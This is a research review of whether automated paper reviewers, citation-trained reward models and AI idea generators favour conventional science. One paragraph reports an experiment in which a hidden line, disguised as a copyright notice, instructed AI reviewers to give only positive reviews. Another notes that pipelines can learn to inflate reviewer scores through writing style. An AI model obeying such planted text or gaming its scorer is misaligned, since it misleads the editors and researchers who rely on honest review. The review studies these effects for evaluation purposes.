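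None of these measures was designed to detect a change in a field's questions or standards. A study that applies a statistical method from economics to a rare skin disease might cite journals that nobody has cited together before, yet it would be normal science in both fields. Copernicus worked from Ptolemy's methods and data, so a modern equivalent of his work could have an ordinary reference list. Boudreau and colleagues titled a 2012 draft of their study *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, but a proposal can pair medical keywords for the first time and still be normal science.

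Disruption is closer to Kuhn's meaning, because scientists who abandon a paradigm presumably stop citing it. But the index can be misleading early on, because people tend to cite both sides while a dispute lasts. Suppose that in its first ten years a revolutionary paper has F = 10, B = 50 and R = 40. Its index is −0.4, which would classify it as work that consolidates the old view. If the new theory then wins and 200 more papers cite it alone, the index rises to about 0.53. A convenient laboratory technique can also replace its predecessors in citations without changing the questions scientists ask.

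A pipeline can't use the index to choose between new ideas, because the index requires years of later citations. Researchers can use it to test scorers on old papers, and some have started to compare it with automated review scores.

The grant competition is the closest human comparison to a pipeline that ranks untested ideas. It suggests a penalty of up to about one standard deviation for the most novel proposals. The penalty grew towards the top of the novelty scale, so it could be larger for reframings. But this estimate comes from a single competition in one area of medicine, and even its most novel proposals were probably normal science.

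## Whether automated reviewers and reward models mark down unconventional work

Automated reviewers are easier than people to test for a penalty on unconventional work, because they can score thousands of old papers whose later influence is already known. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Pre-review to Peer review*. They collected 28,033 papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes conference submissions with their reviews. Nearly all were computing papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. They then had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) score the full text of each paper from 1 to 10.

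For the papers with the necessary data, Akella and colleagues correlated the scores with citations after five years and with the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work but not its sources. They also correlated the scores with the novelty and conventionality of each paper's reference list.

| Outcome | Human reviewers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
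| Disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Novelty | −0.10 | about 0.04 to 0.10 (most models) |
| Conventionality | −0.13 | about 0.05 to 0.15 |

Human reviewers and models both tended to give more disruptive papers lower scores. This tendency was strongest in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, which was also better than the human reviewers at identifying papers that were later cited.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.21 means disruption accounts for about 4% of the variation in the model's scores. But disruption would matter more under strict selection. Suppose scores and disruption are normally distributed and a pipeline keeps the top-scoring 5% of papers. It would keep about 3.3% of papers that are two standard deviations more disruptive than average if it used the human scores, and 1.7% if it used the model's.

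The −0.21 correlation is weak evidence for the scoring claim, because the claim is about papers of equal worth and the correlation doesn't compare such papers. Missing reference data also inflates disruption scores, so a reviewer who rightly marked down obscure papers with missing data would produce a negative correlation too.

The sample may also be small. Akella and colleagues don't say how many papers these correlations are based on, but a later experiment on the same subset used 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b. With a sample of that size, the difference between −0.21 and −0.09 could be due to chance, particularly since gpt-oss-120b had the most negative result of the nine models.

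The models also came out after the papers, so their training data may have included some of the papers, along with later work that praised or ignored them. That could explain why the models' scores track citations, as well as part of the result on disruption. If researchers usually cite famous machine-learning papers together with their sources, those papers have a low disruption index. A model that recognised them and scored them highly would then appear to mark down disruptive work.

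The novelty row seems to favour the models, but its meaning is uncertain. Both measures come from the z-scores for journal pairings, where lower numbers mean more unusual pairings, and Akella and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign for novelty. If they didn't, both rows mean that the models favoured familiar combinations and the human reviewers favoured unusual ones, which would also explain why the signs in the two rows match.

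Even the penalty from human reviewers depends on how one measures disruption. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with a newer measure, which uses the citation network to give each paper one vector for the work it draws on and another for the work that follows it. The further apart the two vectors point, the more the paper has changed the direction of research. The measure's correlation with the average review score was −0.003, effectively zero.

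Huang lists the sample for that correlation as 8,586 accepted papers, and leaving out rejected papers would weaken any relationship. But rejected papers had almost the same average disruption as accepted ones (0.762 and 0.760). A penalty could still exist among the 71% of rejected submissions that Huang could not find anywhere else. Testing Akella and colleagues' nine models against the newer measure would be an easy way to find out whether the models' penalty also disappears.

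### What automated reviewers object to

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference to look for what in a paper lowers its score, which correlations don't show. They submitted 100 human-written ICLR papers and papers a language model had written on the same keywords. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 acted as three reviewers, as the authors replying to them and as the official who sums up. Papers that averaged below 6 went back for revision based on the reviews, for up to six rounds.

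Revision generally raised scores, but some human-written papers kept scoring low through repeated rounds. These papers tended to contain critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness, and human judges considered them valuable. This may be the closest anyone has come to seeing an automated reviewer mark down a challenge to a field's practices. But a paper can discuss fairness without reframing its field, since its methods and questions can still be entirely conventional. The low-scoring papers must also be only a fraction of 100.

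The simulated reviewers also preferred machine-written papers. In comparisons between papers on the same keywords, machine-written papers won 66% of the time and human-written papers won 26%, although human judges had no such preference. Li and colleagues attribute this to writing style, since the simulated reviewers favoured concise prose with a varied and complex vocabulary.

To save time, the agent that wrote the papers predicted the results instead of running experiments, which may also explain the higher scores. Predicted results can be tidier than real ones, and they are unlikely to include an anomaly, because the model fills in the most likely outcome. So the simulated reviewers gave their higher scores to papers that had almost no chance of containing the kind of observation that starts a scientific revolution.

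A larger comparison suggests that automated reviewers differ widely in how harsh they are. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Most were more generous than the official reviewers, and Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous on some sets, by as much as 2.4 points out of 10. But GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how many unusual ideas survive.

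Nearly all the models also devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did (20 percentage points less for GPT-5-mini), and several devoted more to reproducibility (13 points more for GPT-4.1-mini). The same paper summarises Zhu and colleagues' earlier study of more than 1,400 papers, in which human reviewers prioritised novelty and clarity while models emphasised empirical rigour.

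Neither study tested unconventional work separately, and the differences could help or hurt it. New concepts are often hard to explain at first, so a reviewer that gives less weight to clarity might score them higher. But early evidence for a new approach is often rough, and giving more weight to rigour would lower its score.

Another study that *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* summarises, by Ye and colleagues, found that models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that authors had already disclosed. This tendency looks more clearly harmful. If a paper proposes a new theory and lists the old theory's successes that it can't yet match, a model may repeat the list as reasons to reject the paper. Authors who follow the norm that Thais and colleagues proposed, and point out conflicts with established findings, could then receive lower scores.

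### Gaming and agreement between reviewers

A paper's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the research. A second experiment in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used an altered font so that a line at the top of each paper looked like a copyright notice to human readers, but software extracted it as an instruction to give only a positive review. This raised the scores of many low-scoring papers to the level for acceptance, although some model families were much less affected than others.

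There is no obvious reason for a pipeline that writes its own papers to include hidden instructions. But if it learns from an automated reviewer's scores, it can pick up subtler ways to raise them, such as the writing style that did well in *LLM-REVal*. This hurts reframings even if the reviewer isn't biased against them, because a pipeline has room for only so many ideas, and conventional ideas written in that style would take up more of it.

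Using several models as reviewers might help if they disagreed with one another, but their reviews sound alike. The 12 models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used a more standardised vocabulary than people did. Akella and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b wrote a review, there was typically little more than one plausible next word at each step. Similar wording doesn't have to mean similar verdicts, but Huang found that models' ratings were correlated too. When five models from four companies rated the disruptive potential of the same 2,000 papers, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.60.

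In the earlier toy calculation with equal spreads, a single cut puts reframings at a twelvefold disadvantage. A second cut raises this to 150-fold if the two scores are independent, but to roughly 27-fold if they have a correlation of 0.6 within each group. So a second model from another company adds less bias than an equally biased independent reviewer would, but its score also provides less new information.

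### Scorers meant to detect importance

Ordinary review forms have no question about whether a paper will change its field, so a scorer designed to identify important work might do better. Developers of such a scorer have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and most have used some form of past recognition.

Huang asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each ICLR paper's disruptive potential from 0 to 10 from only the title and abstract, and told it that disruption is different from quality, novelty and citations. Huang then checked the ratings against the 2% of papers with the most citations from other ICLR papers. A paper from this group outscored a randomly chosen other paper only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

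The standard behind this apparent failure is questionable, because a rater told to separate disruption from citations shouldn't be expected to find the most cited papers. The newer disruption measure did much better on the same test, at 83%, but it is calculated from the same citation network and, like the older index, can't be used on new ideas.

Huang's other check compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of a Claude model, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75%. That check used 50 papers, of which Claude had marked nine as disruptive, and two runs of Claude agreed with each other only modestly. Because the first check measures recognition by the field and the second measures agreement with another language model, neither can establish whether GPT-4o-mini can identify a reframing.

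Huang also sorted influential papers into types, including disruptive papers that reviewers underrated. On average, these papers ranked 59 percentile points higher on disruption than on review scores. This gap is not evidence of bias, because the type is defined partly by low or disputed review scores. More usefully, Huang found that review scores exceeded later disruption in fashionable topics such as text-to-video generation and fell below it in less common ones such as quantum machine learning. A reward model trained on those scores could learn to favor fashionable topics.

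In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) present a test of research taste in six disciplines and suggest that automated research systems could use it as a basis for ranking ideas. The correct answer for each of the test's 300 papers is a weighted score out of 100.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
| Prestige of the journal | 15.3% |
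| Conceptual innovation | 12.9% |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% |
| Semantic novelty | 11.6% |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% |
| Disruptiveness | 8.9% |

Disruptiveness counts for less in the benchmark's total score than the number of authors and countries. A lone researcher's paper that scored 100 for disruptiveness, conceptual innovation and semantic novelty, and 20 for everything else, would total about 47, below the benchmark's average of 53. A paper that scored 20 on those three and 80 on the rest would total about 60. One of the benchmark's real examples, a 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms, scores 79 for disruptiveness and 46 overall.

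The weights are based on past recognition. Gao and colleagues trained statistical models on 998 quantum physics papers to predict citations and journal prestige from the other components, and weighted each component by how much it helped. Disruptiveness therefore counts only to the extent that it went along with citations and journal prestige. A model that did perfectly on this benchmark would, almost by construction, score papers conservatively.

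None of the ten models tested was close to perfect, and across all the set-ups their ratings of disruptiveness, conceptual innovation and semantic novelty had almost no correlation with the benchmark's values. The models usually did best when they could look up a paper's citations, journal and authors in a database, which isn't possible for an unpublished idea. Gao and colleagues have no expert judgements yet, so it isn't clear whether the models or the benchmark's formulas are worse at measuring novelty.

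Tools that check only novelty also take their standards from the existing field. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents one that compares a submission with related papers and writes a verdict. On 182 ICLR submissions, its conclusions agreed with human reviewers' 75% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4.1 ran the tool, combined the human reviewers' comments into a reference answer and judged whether the tool's output matched it, which may have raised the 75% figure. When the tool disagreed with reviewers, it more often erred towards calling a paper novel, so it doesn't seem especially harsh. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that first sorts earlier work into non-overlapping categories, which could make it awkward to place a paper that redraws them.

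### Reward models trained on citations

Reward models matter more than benchmarks because developers use their output to train the systems that propose ideas. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one on citation data. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained a language model to read the titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations, rewarding it for each correct prediction. The best version was right on 83% of test pairs, up from 70% before training.

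The stated goal of this work is broader than the labels. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect each year, added up for ever:

I(p) = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …,

where cₜ is the number of new citations in year t. A reframing that the field ignores for ten years and then cites for fifty would do very well on this definition. But the labels can include only the citations that have arrived so far. The reward model also got 83% on papers published in 2025, which had little time to collect any. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss papers whose influence comes late.

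A reward model could also be 83% accurate while getting every reframing wrong. If one pair in a hundred contains a reframing that deserves to win, always picking the other paper in those pairs lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

The best evidence for this reward model is that its judgement carries over between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers picked the more cited physics paper 71% of the time, up from 64% before training. If papers succeeded only by meeting their own field's standards, training on one field shouldn't have helped in another. Perhaps the model learned something that would also hold if a field's standards changed, such as how widely a result applies. It could also have learned to recognise a confident abstract or a broad topic, which conventional papers can have as easily as reframings. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched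 some test pairs by author, institution and topic, but those controls don't rule out an effect of style.

The model trained on citations also predicted which of two ICLR papers had the higher review score, with 88% accuracy, so review scores and citations largely rank papers the same way, at least in the pairs tested. A pipeline that used one to check the other would get less independent information than it seems.

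Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the reward model to train an idea generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, the reward model compares every pair of them, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three other language models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training, and picked the later ones for 81.5% of the papers. When the reward came from a model with no training on citations, the figure was still 73%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about three-quarters of the gain came without the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these results reflect only the judgments of language models. Proposing follow-ups to a highly cited paper is also close to normal science, even before any scoring starts.

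### Inherited bias and added bias

Akella and colleagues' numbers allow a rough check of whether a conservative scorer copied its bias from people. The models' scores correlated with the human reviewers' scores at about 0.15, and the human scores correlated with disruption at −0.09. If a model were simply a noisy copy of the reviewers, its scores would correlate with disruption at about 0.15 × −0.09, or −0.01. For gpt-oss-120b, the correlation was −0.21. If that number is right, hardly any of the penalty came from imitating these reviewers' verdicts.

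The apparent penalty could still come from people indirectly. Language models learn from the papers that scientists chose to write and cite, and a field's literature may be more conservative than its reviewers. Or the model may have recognised well-known papers, and much of the penalty would then vanish for new ideas. Scoring papers that appeared after the model's training would separate these explanations, though researchers would have to wait several years for citations to accumulate.

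The low scores for critical statements in *LLM-REVal* are more likely to reflect a bias that the model adds, because human judges valued the same papers. Developers can look for this kind of bias by having people and models score the same work, and can then adjust the prompt or the training. In a similar attempt, Akella and colleagues told models that most papers should score between 4 and 7 and that only "paradigm-shifting work" deserved a 9 or 10, and let them reason for longer. The average gap between gpt-oss-120b's scores and the human ones fell from 1.9 points to 1.1. They don't report whether disruptive papers scored any better.

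Making a scorer agree more closely with people can't remove a bias that those people have. The better the reward model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* predicts citations, the more closely it reproduces any bias they contain. To detect an inherited bias, researchers need a measure of an idea's worth that doesn't depend on early recognition. For example, they could test a random sample of the ideas that a scorer rejected and count how many work.

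## How novel experts judge single AI-generated ideas to be

In the first large blinded comparison, experts judged AI-generated ideas to be more novel than human ideas. They should have found the AI-generated ideas stale if automated research is as conservative as its critics fear.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus, and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both, but nobody reviewed their own). The AI ideas came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each topic, the agent read related papers, generated 4,000 ideas, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so in a tournament. One of the researchers running the study also picked a second set of ideas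 by hand from the agent's output.

People and the agent worked on the same seven topics and filled in the same template. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small check, experts could tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones only half the time. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's choice | AI ideas, person's choice |
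|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty scores was statistically significant whether each data point was a review, an idea or a reviewer. It was a bit under half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen score for an AI idea would be higher than a randomly chosen score for a human idea roughly 62% of the time.

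The human ideas were not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, adds that the study compared AI ideas selected from a large sample with a single idea from each person. The agent kept about seven of 200 ideas per topic. If its ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with a reviewer's novelty score, that selection would raise the average score by about 0.44 standard deviations, nearly the whole gap between the AI and human ideas. The ranker hardly agreed with the reviewers, so the true correlation was probably lower and selection may explain only part of the gap.

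The result counts against a strong form of the generation claim, that models produce only what experts already know. It also counts slightly against the scoring claim, because Si and colleagues chose their ranker for often being able to tell accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones, and it still let through ideas that experts found novel. The reviewers' overall scores also rose with novelty (a correlation of 0.73) and had almost no relationship with feasibility. In Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition, medical evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but the researchers computed novelty from keywords. In Si and colleagues' study, the same person scored both novelty and the idea overall, and someone who liked an idea may have scored it generously on everything.

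We learn little about reframings from these results, because a high novelty score in this study means an unfamiliar answer to an accepted question. The topics fixed the questions in advance, for example how to prompt a model so that it makes fewer factual errors. Each proposal needed a method and a step-by-step experiment plan, and the agent's reading list left out position papers, surveys and analyses. A proposal that the field was measuring the wrong thing would have been hard to fit into this template.

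### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the first study to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
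|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores and lost their lead. They finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

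The people carrying out the ideas don't seem to have spoiled them. They made about three changes per project, all to experimental details. In six AI projects they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six doesn't change the result. The larger reason is that reviewers now had results, whereas before they had often assumed that the method would work.

That explains the fall in effectiveness, but a disappointing result shouldn't change whether anybody has had the idea before. Perhaps reviewers can see more easily how little of a proposal is new once they have a working version, or they were disappointed and marked down everything, but we can't tell which from the scores.

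Scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, which is the more worrying finding for a pipeline. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them. A scorer that ranks untested ideas as these experts did would lose many good ideas of every kind, because of noise rather than a bias against unconventional ideas. Some reframings might score better after execution, since a result can make an implausible idea credible, but this study covered only new ways of prompting language models and doesn't show whether this happens.

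### Searching for the earlier paper

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) changed the reviewers' instructions by telling 13 experts to assume a proposal had copied something and look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-generated documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' agent, four that the same team had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist. They scored each from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works.

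Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, scored 4 or 5 after the earlier papers' authors checked the claim. The figure is 36% if cases where those authors couldn't be reached are included. Only two documents scored 1.

One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step by step. Its "resonance graph", for instance, corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 study had missed this. New terminology seems to have made an old method look new. This is a problem for using novelty scores to find reframings, because a real reframing also tends to arrive with new terminology.

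There is no human figure to compare with the 24%, because the experts looked for copying only in AI-generated documents. Human proposals might also do badly with a reader determined to find a source. The instructions may also have encouraged the experts to see copying, and in four cases the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time, so they could easily have missed sources.

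### Newer models and other sciences

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study outside computing. The researchers took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, gave 26 language models the puzzle behind each one without its authors' hypotheses, and sent the models' hypotheses to those authors. In total, 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them. They rated no human hypotheses, so the study can't show whether AI ideas are more novel than human ones, but it does show how scientists respond to AI ideas they consider novel.

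Scientists gave novelty little weight when judging whether they would adopt an idea. One extra point for novelty raised their willingness to adopt it by 0.12 points, compared with 0.31 for one extra point for probability. An idea that lost a point for probability would therefore need about 2.6 more points for novelty to make up for it. Scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own. An idea that was 0.2 closer to a scientist's own hypothesis, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, was rated about 0.6 points less novel, but at equal ratings the scientist was about 0.26 points more willing to adopt it.

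The study by Bao and colleagues is better evidence for conservative human judgement than the 2024 study is against it. Reviewers in the 2024 study lost nothing by praising a novel proposal that someone else might carry out, whereas Bao and colleagues asked people about ideas for their own research. Some of the caution is sensible, since a hypothesis that is probably false is usually not worth a year of work.

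Bao and colleagues also have some evidence for the generation claim. People rarely propose null hypotheses, such as that one thing has no effect on another, and every model proposed them even less often. Claims that something is absent can matter a great deal to a paradigm, as Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether did.

Expert studies of 2026 models are smaller than the 2024 study and rate AI ideas less favorably. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), blinded experts compared research questions from GPT-5.5 with reference questions on 50 samples. They said many of the generated questions copied the form of a research gap but were less original and more obvious. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert compared 30 pairs, each containing a generated idea and an idea with validated novelty. The expert chose the validated idea every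 time and judged none of the generated ones novel. This result depends on one person's judgment, and 25 of the pairs were included because an AI judge had got them wrong. Both studies also compared AI ideas with a stronger standard than the 2024 study did, which used ideas written to order in ten days. This may explain much of the difference in results.

Blinding is getting harder as well. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers read 32 proposals and correctly identified 79% of the AI-written ones and 72% of the human-written ones. Claude Opus 4.8 classified all 32 correctly. A reviewer who can tell that an AI wrote a proposal may score it on that basis. To address this, *IdeaTaste* (2026) asks reviewers to guess each document's origin as well as rate it. It also includes two models trained before 2026,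 which can't have seen the 2026 papers used for comparison.

### How far raters agree

Two experts often give the same idea different novelty scores. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed the ratings from the 2024 study and found that pairs of reviewers gave the same score on the ten-point scale only 19.6% of the time, and came within a point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.236. Agreement was higher in *CrossTrace* (2026), where three specialists who rated 15 hypotheses, some of them biomedical, reached 0.495 on novelty.

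Averaging helps, but slowly. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is r = 0.236, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.48, and reaching 0.8 would take about 13 reviews. The 2024 study could still detect a difference between two groups of 49 ideas because errors largely cancel across a group. But a pipeline has to select individual ideas, and two or three expert reviews are too few to score one idea reliably.

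Studies also ask raters different questions about novelty. Gottweis and colleagues asked whether anybody had published the hypothesis. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) asked how easily a reader could have inferred from the earlier paper that the method would work, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had people score novelty and obviousness separately. An unpublished idea can still be obvious, such as applying a standard method to a new dataset.

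### Where automated checks and experts part

Some studies find that language models judge novelty about as well as people do. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports that its automated judge differed from the experts in the 2024 study by 1.70 points, while the experts differed from one another by 1.73. That level of agreement is easy to reach because the experts' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the reported figures are average differences, a judge that gave every idea the same middling score would differ from a typical expert by only about 1.4. It is harder to do well without judging novelty when two proposals must be compared directly. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 and two human annotators agreed about 72% of the time on which of two proposals was more original.

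Automated judges seem to agree less with experts in larger or stricter tests. Bao and colleagues prompted three automated judges, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any rating. Existing measures of novelty did little better than guessing when comparing pairs of hypotheses. A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings picked the hypothesis a biologist had found more novel 69% of the time, so models can learn this judgement, at least as scientists make it now. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* found that experts agreed with each other on 60% of comparisons and language models with each other on 52%, but an expert and a model agreed on as few as 22%. The models' errors look systematic, because they kept giving high novelty scores to generated questions that experts found derivative.

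Automated judges also avoid extreme scores, as *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found with six recent models. When most scores are nearly identical, small differences in wording can decide which ideas a pipeline ranks first, though a narrower range of scores wouldn't matter if the order of ideas stayed the same.

Tools that give a yes-or-no verdict disagree even more. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), people checked 45 generated ideas against earlier papers and judged 28 novel and 17 already done. The table shows how many ideas in each group some existing checks rejected.

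| Novelty check | Rejected, of 28 novel ideas | Rejected, of 17 already done |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 27 | 17 |
| Si and colleagues | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist, second version | 14 | 10 |
| AI Scientist, first version | 11 | 11 |
| OpenNovelty style | 8 | 2 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 |

The checks that caught every repeated idea also rejected nearly every novel one. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, and only one person judged each idea, so the exact rates won't generalize. But Gupta and Pruthi report that Si and colleagues' check removed only about 1% of proposals in its original pipeline, so the same method can reject almost nothing or almost everything, depending on its setup.

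Better models still disagree about which ideas are novel. For *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched the literature for work resembling 415 proposed experiments. Claude labelled 387 of them distinct from existing work, while GPT labelled only 298 distinct. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Has anyone rated a change of question?

None of these studies asked experts whether an idea replaced one of their field's questions or standards, though a few came near. The experts who judged GPT-5.5 compared questions instead of methods, but rated how obvious the questions were. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) asked six experts how exciting and "field-shaping" an idea was, which mixes importance with change. A better drug target could shape a field without changing what the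 field counts as a good explanation.

The review form in *rTaste* is the most promising. Reviewers mark whether a hypothesis repeats, checks, varies, explains or builds on a paper, or takes a new direction, and they say who would do or believe something different given a clear answer. But the hypothesis is still compared with only one paper, and a direction that is new relative to that paper can be routine work in the field.

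Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) address the question in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, using Margaret Boden's categories of creativity. They conclude that current methods mostly recombine ideas or explore an existing space, and that transformational creativity remains elusive. However, they categorized each method by how it works, not by ratings of the ideas it produces.

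Experts could score each proposal twice, first by their field's present standards and then assuming the proposal's own standard is right. They could also state which accepted question the proposal would make pointless. A reframing worth testing would score low the first time and high the second. Some nonsense would show the same pattern, so the set should include disguised historical proposals, some that succeeded and some that failed.

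## How varied AI-generated ideas are, and what training does to variety

Experts may judge each of a pipeline's ideas novel even if the pipeline keeps proposing the same few. In the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, the agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. If the agent had drawn at random from 200 equally likely ideas, it would have found them all after about 1,200 attempts, and the other 2,800 would have been repeats. In practice, some ideas are likelier than others, so unusual ones can still turn up late, but a pipeline may have to discard many repeats to reach them.

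### Measuring variety

The count of 200 depends on how alike two ideas must be to count as duplicates. Researchers often avoid choosing a cutoff by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle θ between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The breadth of a collection of n ideas is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

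breadth = (2 / n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos θᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

Tang and Yang used this measure in the largest study of the question so far. They chose 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Five set-ups (a plain language model and four agent frameworks), using five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas. The agent frameworks could also search for papers available at the time. Before the embeddings were computed, a language model reduced every idea and every human paper to its research question and method, which should have removed many differences of style.

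| Average | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers are the starting papers in the breadth row and later papers that cite at least one of them in the other rows.

AI ideas were less broad than human papers in all five set-ups, with all five models and in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, the exception, AI ideas were broader by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. The overall gap is modest, roughly the difference between angles of 64 and 66 degrees.

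Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, yet they had the lowest breadth of any set-up, at 0.541. They seem to have moved in similar directions. The prompt may explain this, because it includes a request for the machine-learning models and datasets to use, whatever the field, alongside a request for novelty. That would have pushed proposals towards machine learning both within the same area and across fields as different as sociology and chemistry.

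The human comparisons are not quite fair to the AI systems. An idea that has to build on five papers will probably fall near the middle of them, whoever writes it. A later human paper may cite one of the five only in passing, and its authors will have read far more than five abstracts. Giving people the same five abstracts and instructions would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

Breadth is also a very weak indicator of whether a collection contains a reframing. The study produced about 1,400 ideas per research area. Adding one completely unrelated idea, at a distance of 1 from all the others, to a collection of that size would raise its breadth from 0.554 to just under 0.555. Breadth would therefore barely change whether a pipeline proposed an occasional reframing or its scorer removed every one.

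### New methods for old questions

Another of Tang and Yang's results is more relevant to the claim that pipelines don't propose reframings in the first place. They had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a new research question, while 90.4% contained a new method.

One set of starting papers was about how neural networks that learn from graphs (points joined by links) can capture connections between distant points. All five set-ups kept that question. Their proposals, with names such as PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, mostly recombined the random walks and polynomial methods in the starting papers, which is recognisably normal science.

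The 10.5% figure is rough, though. When three other language models labelled the ideas for new questions, all three agreed in 74% of cases. They disagreed on the other 26%, which is more than twice the share of ideas reported to contain new questions. There is also no figure for human papers, and a similar share of them might count as having a new question, since most human research also keeps its field's questions. A question missing from five abstracts may still be common elsewhere in the field. The share of ideas that changed a field's questions must be much lower than 10.5%, but nobody has checked whether any of the roughly 23,000 ideas behind that figure (10.5% of 219,655) was a reframing.

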